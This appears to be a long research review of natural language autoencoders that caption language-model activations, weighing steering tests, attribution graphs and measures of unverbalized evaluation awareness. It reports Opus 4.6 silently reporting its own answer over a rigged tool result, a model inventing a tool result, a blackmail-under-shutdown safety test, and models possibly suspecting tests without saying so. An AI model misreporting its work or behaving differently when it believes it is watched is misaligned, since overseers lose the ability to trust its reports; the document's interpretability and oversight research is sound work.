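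Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and it still always answered with a number. Any disturbance might have brought back the odd answers, so the researchers also steered with a random vector as a control. This raised the rate of odd answers less.

The share of even answers depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the promised reward and the numerical details of how the computation runs. The experiment doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API, so outsiders will find it hard to repeat. The comparison between steered and unsteered runs can still be sound, because both used the same set-up, but the experiment is a poor guide to how Opus responds to rewards in general.

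Comparison with a random vector also can't rule out the simpler explanation that the vector being tested merely erased the information about the reward, rather than turning the reward into a penalty. Opus gives odd numbers when the reward code is absent, so both would have the same effect. A prompt that asks for any integer, odd or even, would distinguish them, because erasing the reward should give Opus's usual mix of numbers, while a penalty should give mostly odd ones.

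The experiment therefore confirms that the activation at the bracket affects the answer in the direction the caption predicts. This goes further than the rhyme test on Opus. Whether "even numbers are rewarded" accurately describes the state's role depends on what the vector did.

### A latent belief or an added instruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the caption captures a "latent belief" that Opus holds about its situation, upstream of its choice of a number. The "upstream" part is well supported, because the steered token is in the system prompt, before the user's question. Whatever the researchers changed was therefore not a decision about how to answer that question.

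Šekrst and Geld dispute the word "belief". The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so they think Opus may respond to it much as it would to an extra sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised.

This weaker reading seems safer. At the closing bracket, Opus has just processed code about a reward for even numbers, and an activation that represented only the content of that code would produce the same captions and respond to the same edit. The next step would be to add the vector to prompts that never mention rewards. If Opus still avoided even numbers, the vector itself would be supplying the content that made it do so. If the vector worked only in prompts that contained the reward code, that would suggest it alters a state already there, although that state still might not be a belief.

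A study of a different model shows that vectors from edited captions can work far from the activations they came from. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models often stop to check their work in a paragraph that begins with "Wait" or "Hmm". The NLA's captions end with a paragraph about what text is likely to come next, and Vitenko replaced that paragraph with one of two fixed texts. In the doubt edit, the predicted sentence was "Wait, let me double-check that", and in the continue edit, it was one that carried on with the calculation.

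In the first experiment, Vitenko made one low-strength edit (0.25) at a single paragraph break and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt. The test used two breaks from each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a "Wait" paragraph.

| Added at the paragraph break | Doubt follows, before an ordinary paragraph | Doubt follows, before a "Wait" paragraph |
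|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| Continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |

Each edit had the effect its words suggest, while the random vector did not have these effects. Compared with the random vector, the doubt edit raised doubt by 28.6 points before ordinary paragraphs, and the continue edit lowered it by 19.9 points before "Wait" paragraphs. As in the rhyme experiment, though, the text for the doubt edit contained the word that counted as success.

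Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 paragraph breaks in a single solution into one fixed direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8 per cent less, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Random directions of the same strength did not shorten its output in a comparable test.

Nobody captioned the activations in those other problems, so the steering there could not have depended on accurate captions of them. Even at the original 35 breaks, the captions may not have been necessary. The reconstructor might have produced a similar direction from hand-written sentences about checking and continuing, but Vitenko did not test this. The only caption shown in full comes from a later rebuild of nearly the same direction. It correctly describes a contradiction in the solution but supports this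 with an invented quotation, which the edit left in.

This fits Šekrst and Geld's reading well. Editing a caption is at least partly a way of writing an instruction as a vector, and the model may follow that instruction whether or not the original caption was accurate. The experiment shows that successful steering alone doesn't rule out this explanation for the reward edit, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

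### The tool result that Claude ignored

Two other cases involve evidence that doesn't come from the reconstructor. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. A user told Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

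The captions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then used its stored answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. In the simplest version, the estimate for feature i is

$$a_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature and y is the model's score for the output in question. A feature has a large estimated effect if it is strongly active and small changes to it would change the score a lot.

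The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active while Opus processed the original problem, and another for numbers ending in 92, which was active at the tool's output. Both contributed to Opus's answer, but the link to the precomputed answer was stronger.

The feature was active before the tool had returned anything, which is good evidence that Opus had computed 491 in advance. The graph also supports most of the captions' account of how Opus used this answer. The captions suggested that Opus used its own answer instead of the tool's, but in the graph it drew on both and gave more weight to its own.

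Captions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus was registering the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is a reasonable interpretation of the timing, but it is based only on the captions. Features for numbers ending in 91 and 92 can't confirm or refute it.

The estimates can miss a cause that has a backup, because the formula accounts only for small changes. If either of two features is enough on its own to produce "491", slightly weakening one changes nothing, and both may get a score near zero.

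Another problem is that these graphs describe a stand-in for the model. The graph in the Dallas study traced a replacement model, and SAE features only approximate the real activations. Šekrst and Geld compare this to how biologists use model organisms, studying a convenient species and inferring by similarity what holds for another. Researchers judge the stand-in by whether its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a stand-in could pass this test even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing in Claude.

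The interventions on Claude itself reduced this problem in the Dallas study, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report none for the tool result. A simple check would be to give Opus a calculation it can't do without a tool. If Opus disregards the tool because it has precomputed an answer, it should report whatever the tool returns for this calculation.

### Russian replies to English prompts

In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the prompt mentioned vodka and the reply was in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because captions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne". According to the captions, Opus was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

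The researchers looked at five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, captions referred to the language of the reply long before Opus switched to it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the captioning model was not just naming languages at random.

This pattern suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, Opus would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language and answer in that language. The researchers searched the data and found examples like this.

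The find is impressive because the captions led to it. As the researchers point out, it is hard to see what question would have prompted an activation oracle to suggest the same thing. In a second case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, after its reasoning had arrived at 24. Before reading any captions, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, so the captions deserve less credit for that idea.

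The malformed data confirms a hypothesis about where the behaviour came from. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, credits captions with helping the company find the training data "that caused this". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more cautiously describe the data as corroborating their hypothesis. Establishing the cause would require retraining the model without the faulty examples and checking whether the switching stopped.

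The data also can't show what the activations were doing. According to the captions, Opus inferred that the user's native language was Russian. But faulty examples could equally have taught Opus to associate certain features of a prompt directly with a Russian reply, without representing the user. In both cases the activations would probably contain something about Russian, and the captions would mention it early.

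The case is good evidence that a state related to the reply's language was present before the switch. It doesn't directly test whether that state affected the output, because nobody altered it, nor does it confirm the claim about the user. A suitable edit test would change "the user is a native Russian speaker" to "the user is a native English speaker who is writing about Russia". If the state represents the user's language, this edit should reduce Russian replies even though the caption still mentions Russia.

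As in the reward-model audit, the captions may also have drawn on the captioning model's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their NLAs from early versions of the Claude models under study, so this NLA may have started from a version already trained on the malformed examples. In that case, the timing of the mentions would be less reliable evidence about Opus's activations.

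### What interventions can disturb

Steering can change the output for reasons unrelated to the caption. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and α times as long, it turns the activation by arctan α. That is about 27 degrees at α = 0.5 and 45 degrees at α = 1, where the activation also becomes 41 per cent longer. The later layers may never have processed a vector like that in training, so their response could reflect how they handle unfamiliar input rather than what the original activation normally does.

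Vitenko chose a low strength for the single edits because, at higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer show that the effect depended on the meaning of the words.

Strong steering also had side effects when Vitenko used the averaged direction on competition mathematics. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its solutions. In a larger, 235-billion-parameter model of the same family, 39 per cent of outputs ran to the length limit when Vitenko raised the strength from the usual 1.5 to 2.

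A side effect can be mistaken for success. The measure of doubt counted only English words such as "Wait", so a model that switched to checking its work in Chinese would appear to have stopped checking. In the reward experiment, the researchers confirmed that every answer was still a number, but this guards against the mistake only partly, because a model can write an ordinary number for an abnormal reason.

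### Testing role claims one at a time

Šekrst and Geld propose running the edit test routinely after captioning. A researcher would separate each caption into identifying claims and role claims, then change one role claim and compare the reconstructions. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher steers the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

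For their caption about an apologetic state, the researcher might change "the model deciding to soften bad news" to "the model deciding to state bad news bluntly", and leave the part about "sorry" and "unfortunately" as it is. The prediction is that the model will become blunter. The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
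| The reconstruction doesn't change | The reconstruction score gives the claim no support | The claim may still be true |
| The reconstruction changes, but steering does no more than a random vector | The claim has failed to predict an effect at this layer and token | The role may depend on another layer or several tokens, or the reconstructor may have translated the words badly |
| Steering changes the output in some other way | Evidence against the claim | The new wording may have moved the vector in an unintended direction |
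| The model becomes blunter | A change at this point can affect bluntness as the claim predicts | The original activation may not have played this role, and another description may fit equally well |

The proposal is clearly better than relying on the reconstruction score, because it can catch errors that the score can't. In the invented example, exchanging all the captions left the score unchanged. The state that softens bad news has the caption "choosing a rhyme", and the reconstructor outputs the rhyming state when it reads "recalling a capital". If the captions were accurate, changing "choosing a rhyme" to "recalling a capital" would make the model recall a capital. Steering would instead push it towards rhyming, and this mismatch would reveal that the captions are a code.

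False claims that are close to the truth are harder to catch. If the caption described the model as "apologising for its own mistake", an edit that removed the apology might also make the model blunter, and the false claim would pass the test. To distinguish this claim from the one about softening bad news, the researcher needs a test where the two claims imply different results. The researcher could use prompts where the model has bad news to deliver but has made no mistake, and measure how directly it states the news, ignoring whether it apologises.

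The rule for edits that don't change the reconstruction also needs a threshold. Almost any edit will move the vector slightly, and steering can amplify a very small movement. If researchers stopped whenever the reconstruction score stayed about the same, they would skip many claims they could test.

Testing a role claim with one wording of an edit may not be enough either. When Vitenko paraphrased the continue edit five ways, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.754 (an angle of about 41 degrees). A role claim should therefore pass with several wordings and do better than a random vector with each.

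Failed tests need similarly careful interpretation. Vitenko also averaged the doubt edits from the same 35 paragraph breaks, expecting a direction that would make the model doubt more. It produced no clear change in the number of doubting paragraphs at any of three strengths. Subtracting the continue direction at a strength of 0.25 nearly doubled the number, from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. The two directions were almost at right angles, even though the edits they came from have opposite meanings.

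One possible reason is that all 35 breaks came just before the model expressed doubt, so the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add. A researcher who tested only that edit might have mistakenly concluded that the captions were wrong about doubt. Editing a claim towards something the activation doesn't already contain should be a more informative test.

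Šekrst and Geld want any such check to be one that the captioning model could not have adapted to during training. The edit test currently meets this condition because NLA training never involves steering the target. It would no longer do so if developers began rewarding captions for passing the test.

They also suggest matching the amount of testing to the stakes. In exploratory work, it may be enough to label untested role claims as hypotheses and report how often the caption's checkable claims are false. In an audit, they think a role claim should pass an intervention test before it is reported. Each test needs only a few runs of the reconstructor and the target, which is far less work than building an attribution graph for every prompt. But the claim has to predict something observable. Such a prediction is easy to derive from a claim about a rhyme or an odd number, and much harder to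 derive from a claim that the model believes it is being tested, even though researchers have steered that state too.

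## What a caption of one activation leaves out of a computation

Even an NLA caption that passed every intervention test would describe only the activation at one layer and one token. A computation runs through many layers and positions, and it includes the operations that turn each activation into the next. A caption can therefore describe its activation accurately and completely without explaining how the model produced that activation or what the model does with it.

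### Two procedures that share a state

Suppose a model adds 38 and 47 (the model and its procedures are invented). At a middle layer, its activation represents two numbers: T, the sum of the tens digits, and U, the sum of the units digits. Here T is 3 + 4 = 7 and U is 8 + 7 = 15. The model could finish in at least two ways:

- **Carrying.** If U is 10 or more, subtract 10 from U and add 1 to T. This gives 8 and 5, so the answer is 85.
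- **A weighted sum.** Calculate 10T + U, which is 70 + 15 = 85.

The two procedures agree on every pair of two-digit numbers. They also pass through the same activation, which is all that the captioning model C receives. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations under the two procedures, then for every caption z

$$h_1 = h_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C(z \mid h_1) = C(z \mid h_2)$$

The caption "the tens add up to 7 and the units to 15" would be right whether or not the model was about to carry the one. If the caption also said that the model was about to carry, it would be right in only one of those cases. Reconstructing the activation perfectly wouldn't show which, because the activation is the same in both. The earlier steps could differ too. The model might have added 8 and 7 or recalled 15 from a memorised table of digit pairs.

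An intervention could distinguish the two ways of finishing the calculation. If a researcher set U to 25, more than any two digits can add up to, the weighted sum would give 95. The carrying procedure would give 8 tens and 15 in the units place, where only a single digit belongs. A reader couldn't predict either result from the original caption.

In real models, each layer adds to the activation instead of overwriting it, so traces of earlier steps may remain for a caption to mention. The captioning model's weights are copied from the target and might also contain the carrying procedure, but training for reconstruction does little to encourage captions that describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point, and can't currently reveal how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements.

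### The choice of layer and token

What a caption can describe also depends on where the researcher takes the activation. In the reward-model audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint. Its captions mentioned reward-model bias, and some even named the fictional Oxford study that had taught the model about it. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not produce these terms, though they often mentioned individual biases. (The model had learned, for example, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them.)

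The researchers knew to look near the model's midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there, and none at later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLAs in their main evaluations two-thirds of the way through the model. An auditor who examined only that depth would have found several of the model's odd habits, but not the idea that connected them.

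Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with models that keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", their standard NLA produced the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, where they had trained it. The secret word also appeared far more often in captions from the start of the assistant's turn than from anywhere else, so averaging activations over neighbouring tokens made it harder to find.

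By contrast, averaging helped when Qwen3-8B made up a result because a tool was broken, until the window became wider than the made-up passage. Captions from anywhere in that passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. The model may therefore still represent something that a caption doesn't mention, either at another layer or token or across several tokens.

### Looking for a chain of reasoning

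An informal evaluation in July 2026 tested whether captions could reveal reasoning a model does silently. Three open models were given about 900 competition mathematics problems and told to answer without writing out any working. The NLAs released for these models captioned the last activation before each answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the captions.

The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than the other two. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right:

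| Model and result | Caption mentions the model's answer | Caption singles out that answer | At least a hint of relevant reasoning | Resembles a chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, right | 84% | 42% | 76% | 16% |
| Gemma, wrong | 47% | 0% | 14% | 1% |
| Llama, right | 78% | 44% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama, wrong | 38% | 10% | 21% | 0% |

Captions often contained a relevant formula or number, but rarely a connected argument. On the full set, only 6 per cent of the captions before Gemma's right answers resembled a chain of reasoning.

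Some of the hints may not have come from the model's reasoning. As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation captions from the problem statements, without any activations. The best of ten imitations let the reconstructor match the activation about as well as the real caption did, though a single imitation usually did worse. The captioning model might therefore be recovering the problem and the likely answer, then making up a method to connect them. This could also explain why captions look better before right answers, since a sensible method is easier to invent for a correct answer.

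A more charitable explanation is that on most problems there may have been little coherent reasoning to report, since Gemma got only 15 per cent of the full set right and Llama only 18 per cent.

One caption seemed to explain a mistake Gemma made on a math problem. The problem was to find the smallest n for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite (not prime). Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The caption mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the evaluators edited Carmichael numbers out of the caption and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

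However, Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake without the caption. Edits made for other problems also corrected Gemma's answer 17 per cent of the time. Across 65 candidate problems, the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and a randomly chosen edit from another problem corrected 10. Almost any edit seems to have been enough to correct some of these wrong answers.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B with 4,913 problems. A judge decided whether any of five captions mentioned a plausible technique for getting the model's answer. Scores rose early in training, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that longer training may replace information about reasoning with information that helps reconstruction more. The test measures plausibility, so a caption that named a sensible technique the model hadn't used would also have passed.

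### Captioning a sequence of activations

Captions from several layers could show the order in which results appear. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this, although its method produces ranked words instead of captions. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the model's final activations at that position and later ones. The researchers average this effect over positions and a thousand texts, then use the average in place of the remaining layers:

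$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here t is the position of the activation, t′ is the same position or a later one, and norm rescales the vector. High-scoring words are those the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce at position t or later.

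The researchers applied the lens to Claude Opus 4.5 as it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, roughly 71 per cent of the way through the model. The number 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. A caption from a single layer could easily have mentioned only one of these numbers.

The order 21, 42, 49 suggests that Claude evaluated the brackets first. But a model that multiplied out the brackets would also reach 42, as 8 + 34, and 21 could appear without being used. The researchers therefore swapped activations at different depths and confirmed that the numbers affected the answer in the same order.

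Such experiments haven't settled one case in the mathematics evaluation. Asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma correctly answered 20. Captions contained the formula n(n − 3)/2 from layer 38 and the answer from layer 39. This is consistent with Gemma applying the formula, but also with Gemma recalling a memorised answer and the formula alongside it. Gemma could evaluate the formula for n = 8 when asked to directly, which is weak evidence that it used the formula to answer the original question.

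Researchers could also try captioning what each layer adds. Blasi Núñez and colleagues captioned differences between two models, and the change from one layer to the next is also a difference between vectors. But each caption would describe what a layer did to one input, not the rule it follows. If a layer turns 5 into 15, it may have added 10 or multiplied by 3, and researchers would have to test other inputs to find out which.

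Giving the captioning model more activations at once has had mixed results. Bazzani and Mossing's version, which takes activations from 28 layers, was better than the standard NLA at finding secret words that were clearest in early layers, and about as good or better on the other tests. Adding a blend of activations from earlier positions helped it identify when a book was written. Neither change helped captions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

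An NLA given activations from 12 consecutive positions wrote captions that quoted runs of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Quoting the text helps the reconstructor but tells a reader little about what the model did with that text.

Captioning every activation separately would take a lot of computation. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 320 activations, and at about 500 tokens per caption, captioning them all would take up to 160,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to caption every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, even at one layer.

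### What is hard to put into words

A computation can depend on how activations relate to each other. Consider a simplified model that does clock arithmetic by placing its activations for the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart. To add 8 to 7, it starts at 210 degrees and turns another 240, ending at 90 degrees, which represents 3. A caption of the starting activation could correctly say "seven", but it would leave out the circle, because the circle is a pattern formed by all twelve activations. A researcher who read only that caption would have no reason to expect that the model adds by rotating.

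Graded quantities cause a different problem. Suppose an activation contains a level of confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the captioning model divides this range into k equal parts with a word for each. The reconstructor does best by guessing the middle of each part, which gives

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

Describing the model's confidence with three words, such as "low", "medium" and "high", gives an FVE of about 0.89. But 0.49 and 0.51 are both "medium", so if the model answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, the caption omits the difference that determines whether it answers. Captions can include numbers, so language can express such fine distinctions, but reconstruction gives little reward for them.

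The mathematics evaluation found an example of lost detail. It varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and compared the NLAs' reconstructions with the average activation across the variants. For all three NLAs, the average was closer to the true activations than the reconstructions were, so their FVE on this set was below zero. Gemma's captions still responded to the price, but the changes were smaller than the reconstructor's typical error. An NLA can have a good FVE on ordinary text because it distinguishes recipes from court reports, and still have a poor FVE on versions of the same problem.

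A captioning model may be unable to express some information, such as a backdoor trigger. This is speculative, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the limit doesn't appear to have hindered their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that relied on captions would tend to miss whatever captions can't express. A better test would use a model with a known trigger and check whether a probe can detect the trigger in activations whose captions omit it.

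If captions fail a test, researchers still need to work out why. On one classification test, training raised the accuracy of captions from Claude Opus 4.6 only from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the information missing from the captions might also have been absent from the activation, or might have been hard to verbalize, or the test might have been noisy.

### The part of an activation that a model can report

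The researchers also use the Jacobian lens to estimate how much of an activation is in a form the model can readily put into words. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, and the researchers approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, and most SAE features lay outside the J-space.

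This small part strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the vector for each concept into its J-space part, which accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in only 5 per cent.

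The J-space also matters for multi-step reasoning that Claude does not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude first has to compute the intermediate concept "spider". On 90 prompts of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest of it did so in 28 per cent. That 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

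Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Claude can also break lines at about the right length without any number words appearing in the lens. Changing the J-space values for numbers in the forties to those for the sixties didn't move the line break. But when the researchers asked Claude for the length directly, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, including fluent speech, simple recall and grammar.

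There are reasons to expect NLA captions to favour the J-space. The captioning model starts as a copy of the target, and its warm start trains it to name topics and expectations, the kind of content the lens finds. The usual NLA layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, is also within the range where the J-space is most active, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth.

But the reconstruction reward works against describing the J-space part. If that part has 8 per cent of the variance and is independent of everything else, a caption that ignores it loses only 0.08 of FVE. Describing the format and the last few words may raise FVE far more. The decline in Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics scores is consistent with the reward gradually pushing out information about reasoning, though it could have other causes.

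The captions from NLAs with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 may not describe the part of the activation outside the J-space, even though these NLAs recover far more variance than the J-space holds. A reconstructor given the caption "a Spanish recipe" can fill in the grammar and layout that usually go with one. Researchers could test whether captions depend more on the J-space than on the rest of the activation by removing the J-space part from activations, removing an equally large piece of the remainder from copies of them, and comparing how much the captions change.

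The J-space also only approximates what a model can report. The basic lens covers concepts that fit in a single token, while a caption can use whole phrases.

### What a partial caption can add

A caption could report nonlinear information that a linear probe misses. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a researcher wants to know whether they match. A linear probe calculates a score of the form $w_1a + w_2b + c$. The average score is c whether or not the numbers match, so no choice of weights separates the two cases. The product ab is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, and a captioning model could learn to calculate it and write "the two match".

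The target model may never make the comparison. The captioning model may have made it instead, just as the oracle might work out for itself that a user is Irish.

A partial description can also be useful without explaining any process. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age group, after removing texts that gave the answer away. Qwen answered from the text and then from captions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the captions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

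Those captions covered a tiny fraction of Qwen's activations and didn't show how it had detected a writer's native language. They still revealed information that Qwen often failed to give when asked directly. This advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text.

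## Captions that attribute beliefs and intentions

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Claude Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But the captions of its activations include the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

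If Claude did suspect a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company. A reader can check a claim about the text against the text, and a claim about a planned rhyme against the next line. But neither the prompt nor the output shows whether Claude had an unstated suspicion, so the reader has nothing to check this caption against.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates truths about the input, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, including what the model plans or intends. Researchers can check only truths about the input without already knowing what information the model has. The paper also points out that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. Captions about suspicion and deceit may therefore be the most useful, but they are also the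 hardest to verify.

### How often captions mention a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured what they call unverbalized evaluation awareness, meaning that a model believes it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and captioned the activation at each one. A language model then graded each caption, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its captions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 captions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

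They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, and to real traffic for comparison. Claude was counted as aware in two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent for conversations on claude.ai.

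Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one caption makes the result sensitive to rare errors. If the grader marks each caption as aware with probability q, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

If the grader marks 0.1 per cent of captions as aware, 4.9 per cent of transcripts count as aware. If it marks 0.6 per cent, 26 per cent of transcripts do. If it wrongly marked 3 per cent of captions, 78 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. Agreement of 97 per cent on 186 captions can't rule out error rates that would matter here. The low rates on real traffic are better evidence that false alarms are rare, at least for that kind of text.

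Real traffic probably contains few exam questions, whose captions are the hardest to grade. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the main difficulty was telling captions that refer to a benchmark or test from captions that only describe a task's format or subject. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" count as aware (GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions), but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not.

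Claude might recognise the style of GPQA without any view on whether someone is testing it, just as a tutor can recognise a question from an old university entrance exam without believing that they are sitting the exam. The captions from the blackmail test are more direct, and one reads "this is a safety evaluation context".

### When Claude says more than its captions

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and the only one on which the captions showed less awareness than Claude's own words.

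Sampling is part of the reason. A response can run to several thousand tokens, and Claude may mention its suspicion in only a sentence or two. If the mention took up 30 tokens of a hypothetical 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

Sampling doesn't fully explain the gaps, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that captions of tokens next to Claude's statement did not express awareness of being tested. This is the closest the study comes to a case with a known answer, and the captions missed it. A transcript whose captions never mention a test is therefore poor evidence that Claude didn't suspect one. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about the method in the press would treat the absence of such captions as exoneration.

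### Steering and more realistic prompts

The researchers couldn't observe Claude's belief, so they varied conditions that ought to affect it. They compared evaluations with real traffic, and they also used steering vectors. They made these vectors by taking activations for a prompt stating that Claude was being tested and subtracting activations for a matched control prompt. They added the vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the rate of captions that described Claude as aware of being tested, and steering away from it lowered that rate.

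They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One GPQA question asked for the identity of an unknown compound and listed four lettered options. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and named the same four candidates in an ordinary sentence. The rate of aware captions fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise.

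Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but they claim only that the measured rate rises and falls with Claude's belief that it is being tested. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Claude believes this 20 per cent of the time. They recommend using the rate to compare evaluations or conditions.

### From a measure that moves to a belief

The captions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than on real traffic, more often under positive steering, and less often with realistic prompts. The argument that they probably reflect Claude's belief that it is being tested is that all three patterns should appear if they do.

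How much the results support the conclusion depends on what else would have produced them. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved in the same way. Bayes' rule makes the problem clear:

$$\frac{P(\text{belief} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{format} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{format})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{belief})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{format})}$$

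Here "belief" is the hypothesis that the captions reflect a belief about being tested, and "format" is the hypothesis that they reflect formatting. If the result has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds between them.

The realism edits fit this description closely. The new chemistry prompt removed the exam layout, changed the tone and supplied a reason for asking. Any of these changes could explain a fall in aware captions.

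The steering result is harder to explain by format, because the vector came from a statement about testing and probably contained little about benchmark layout. The result shows that captions mention tests when content about testing is present. But the researchers added that content at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so positive steering can't show that the same content was present in ordinary runs.

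Steering away from awareness is more informative. On three alignment evaluations, stronger steering steadily reduced both the captions that described Claude as aware of being tested and Claude's statements of suspicion. Something along that direction apparently contributes to what Claude says about being tested, which is one of the effects a suspicion should have.

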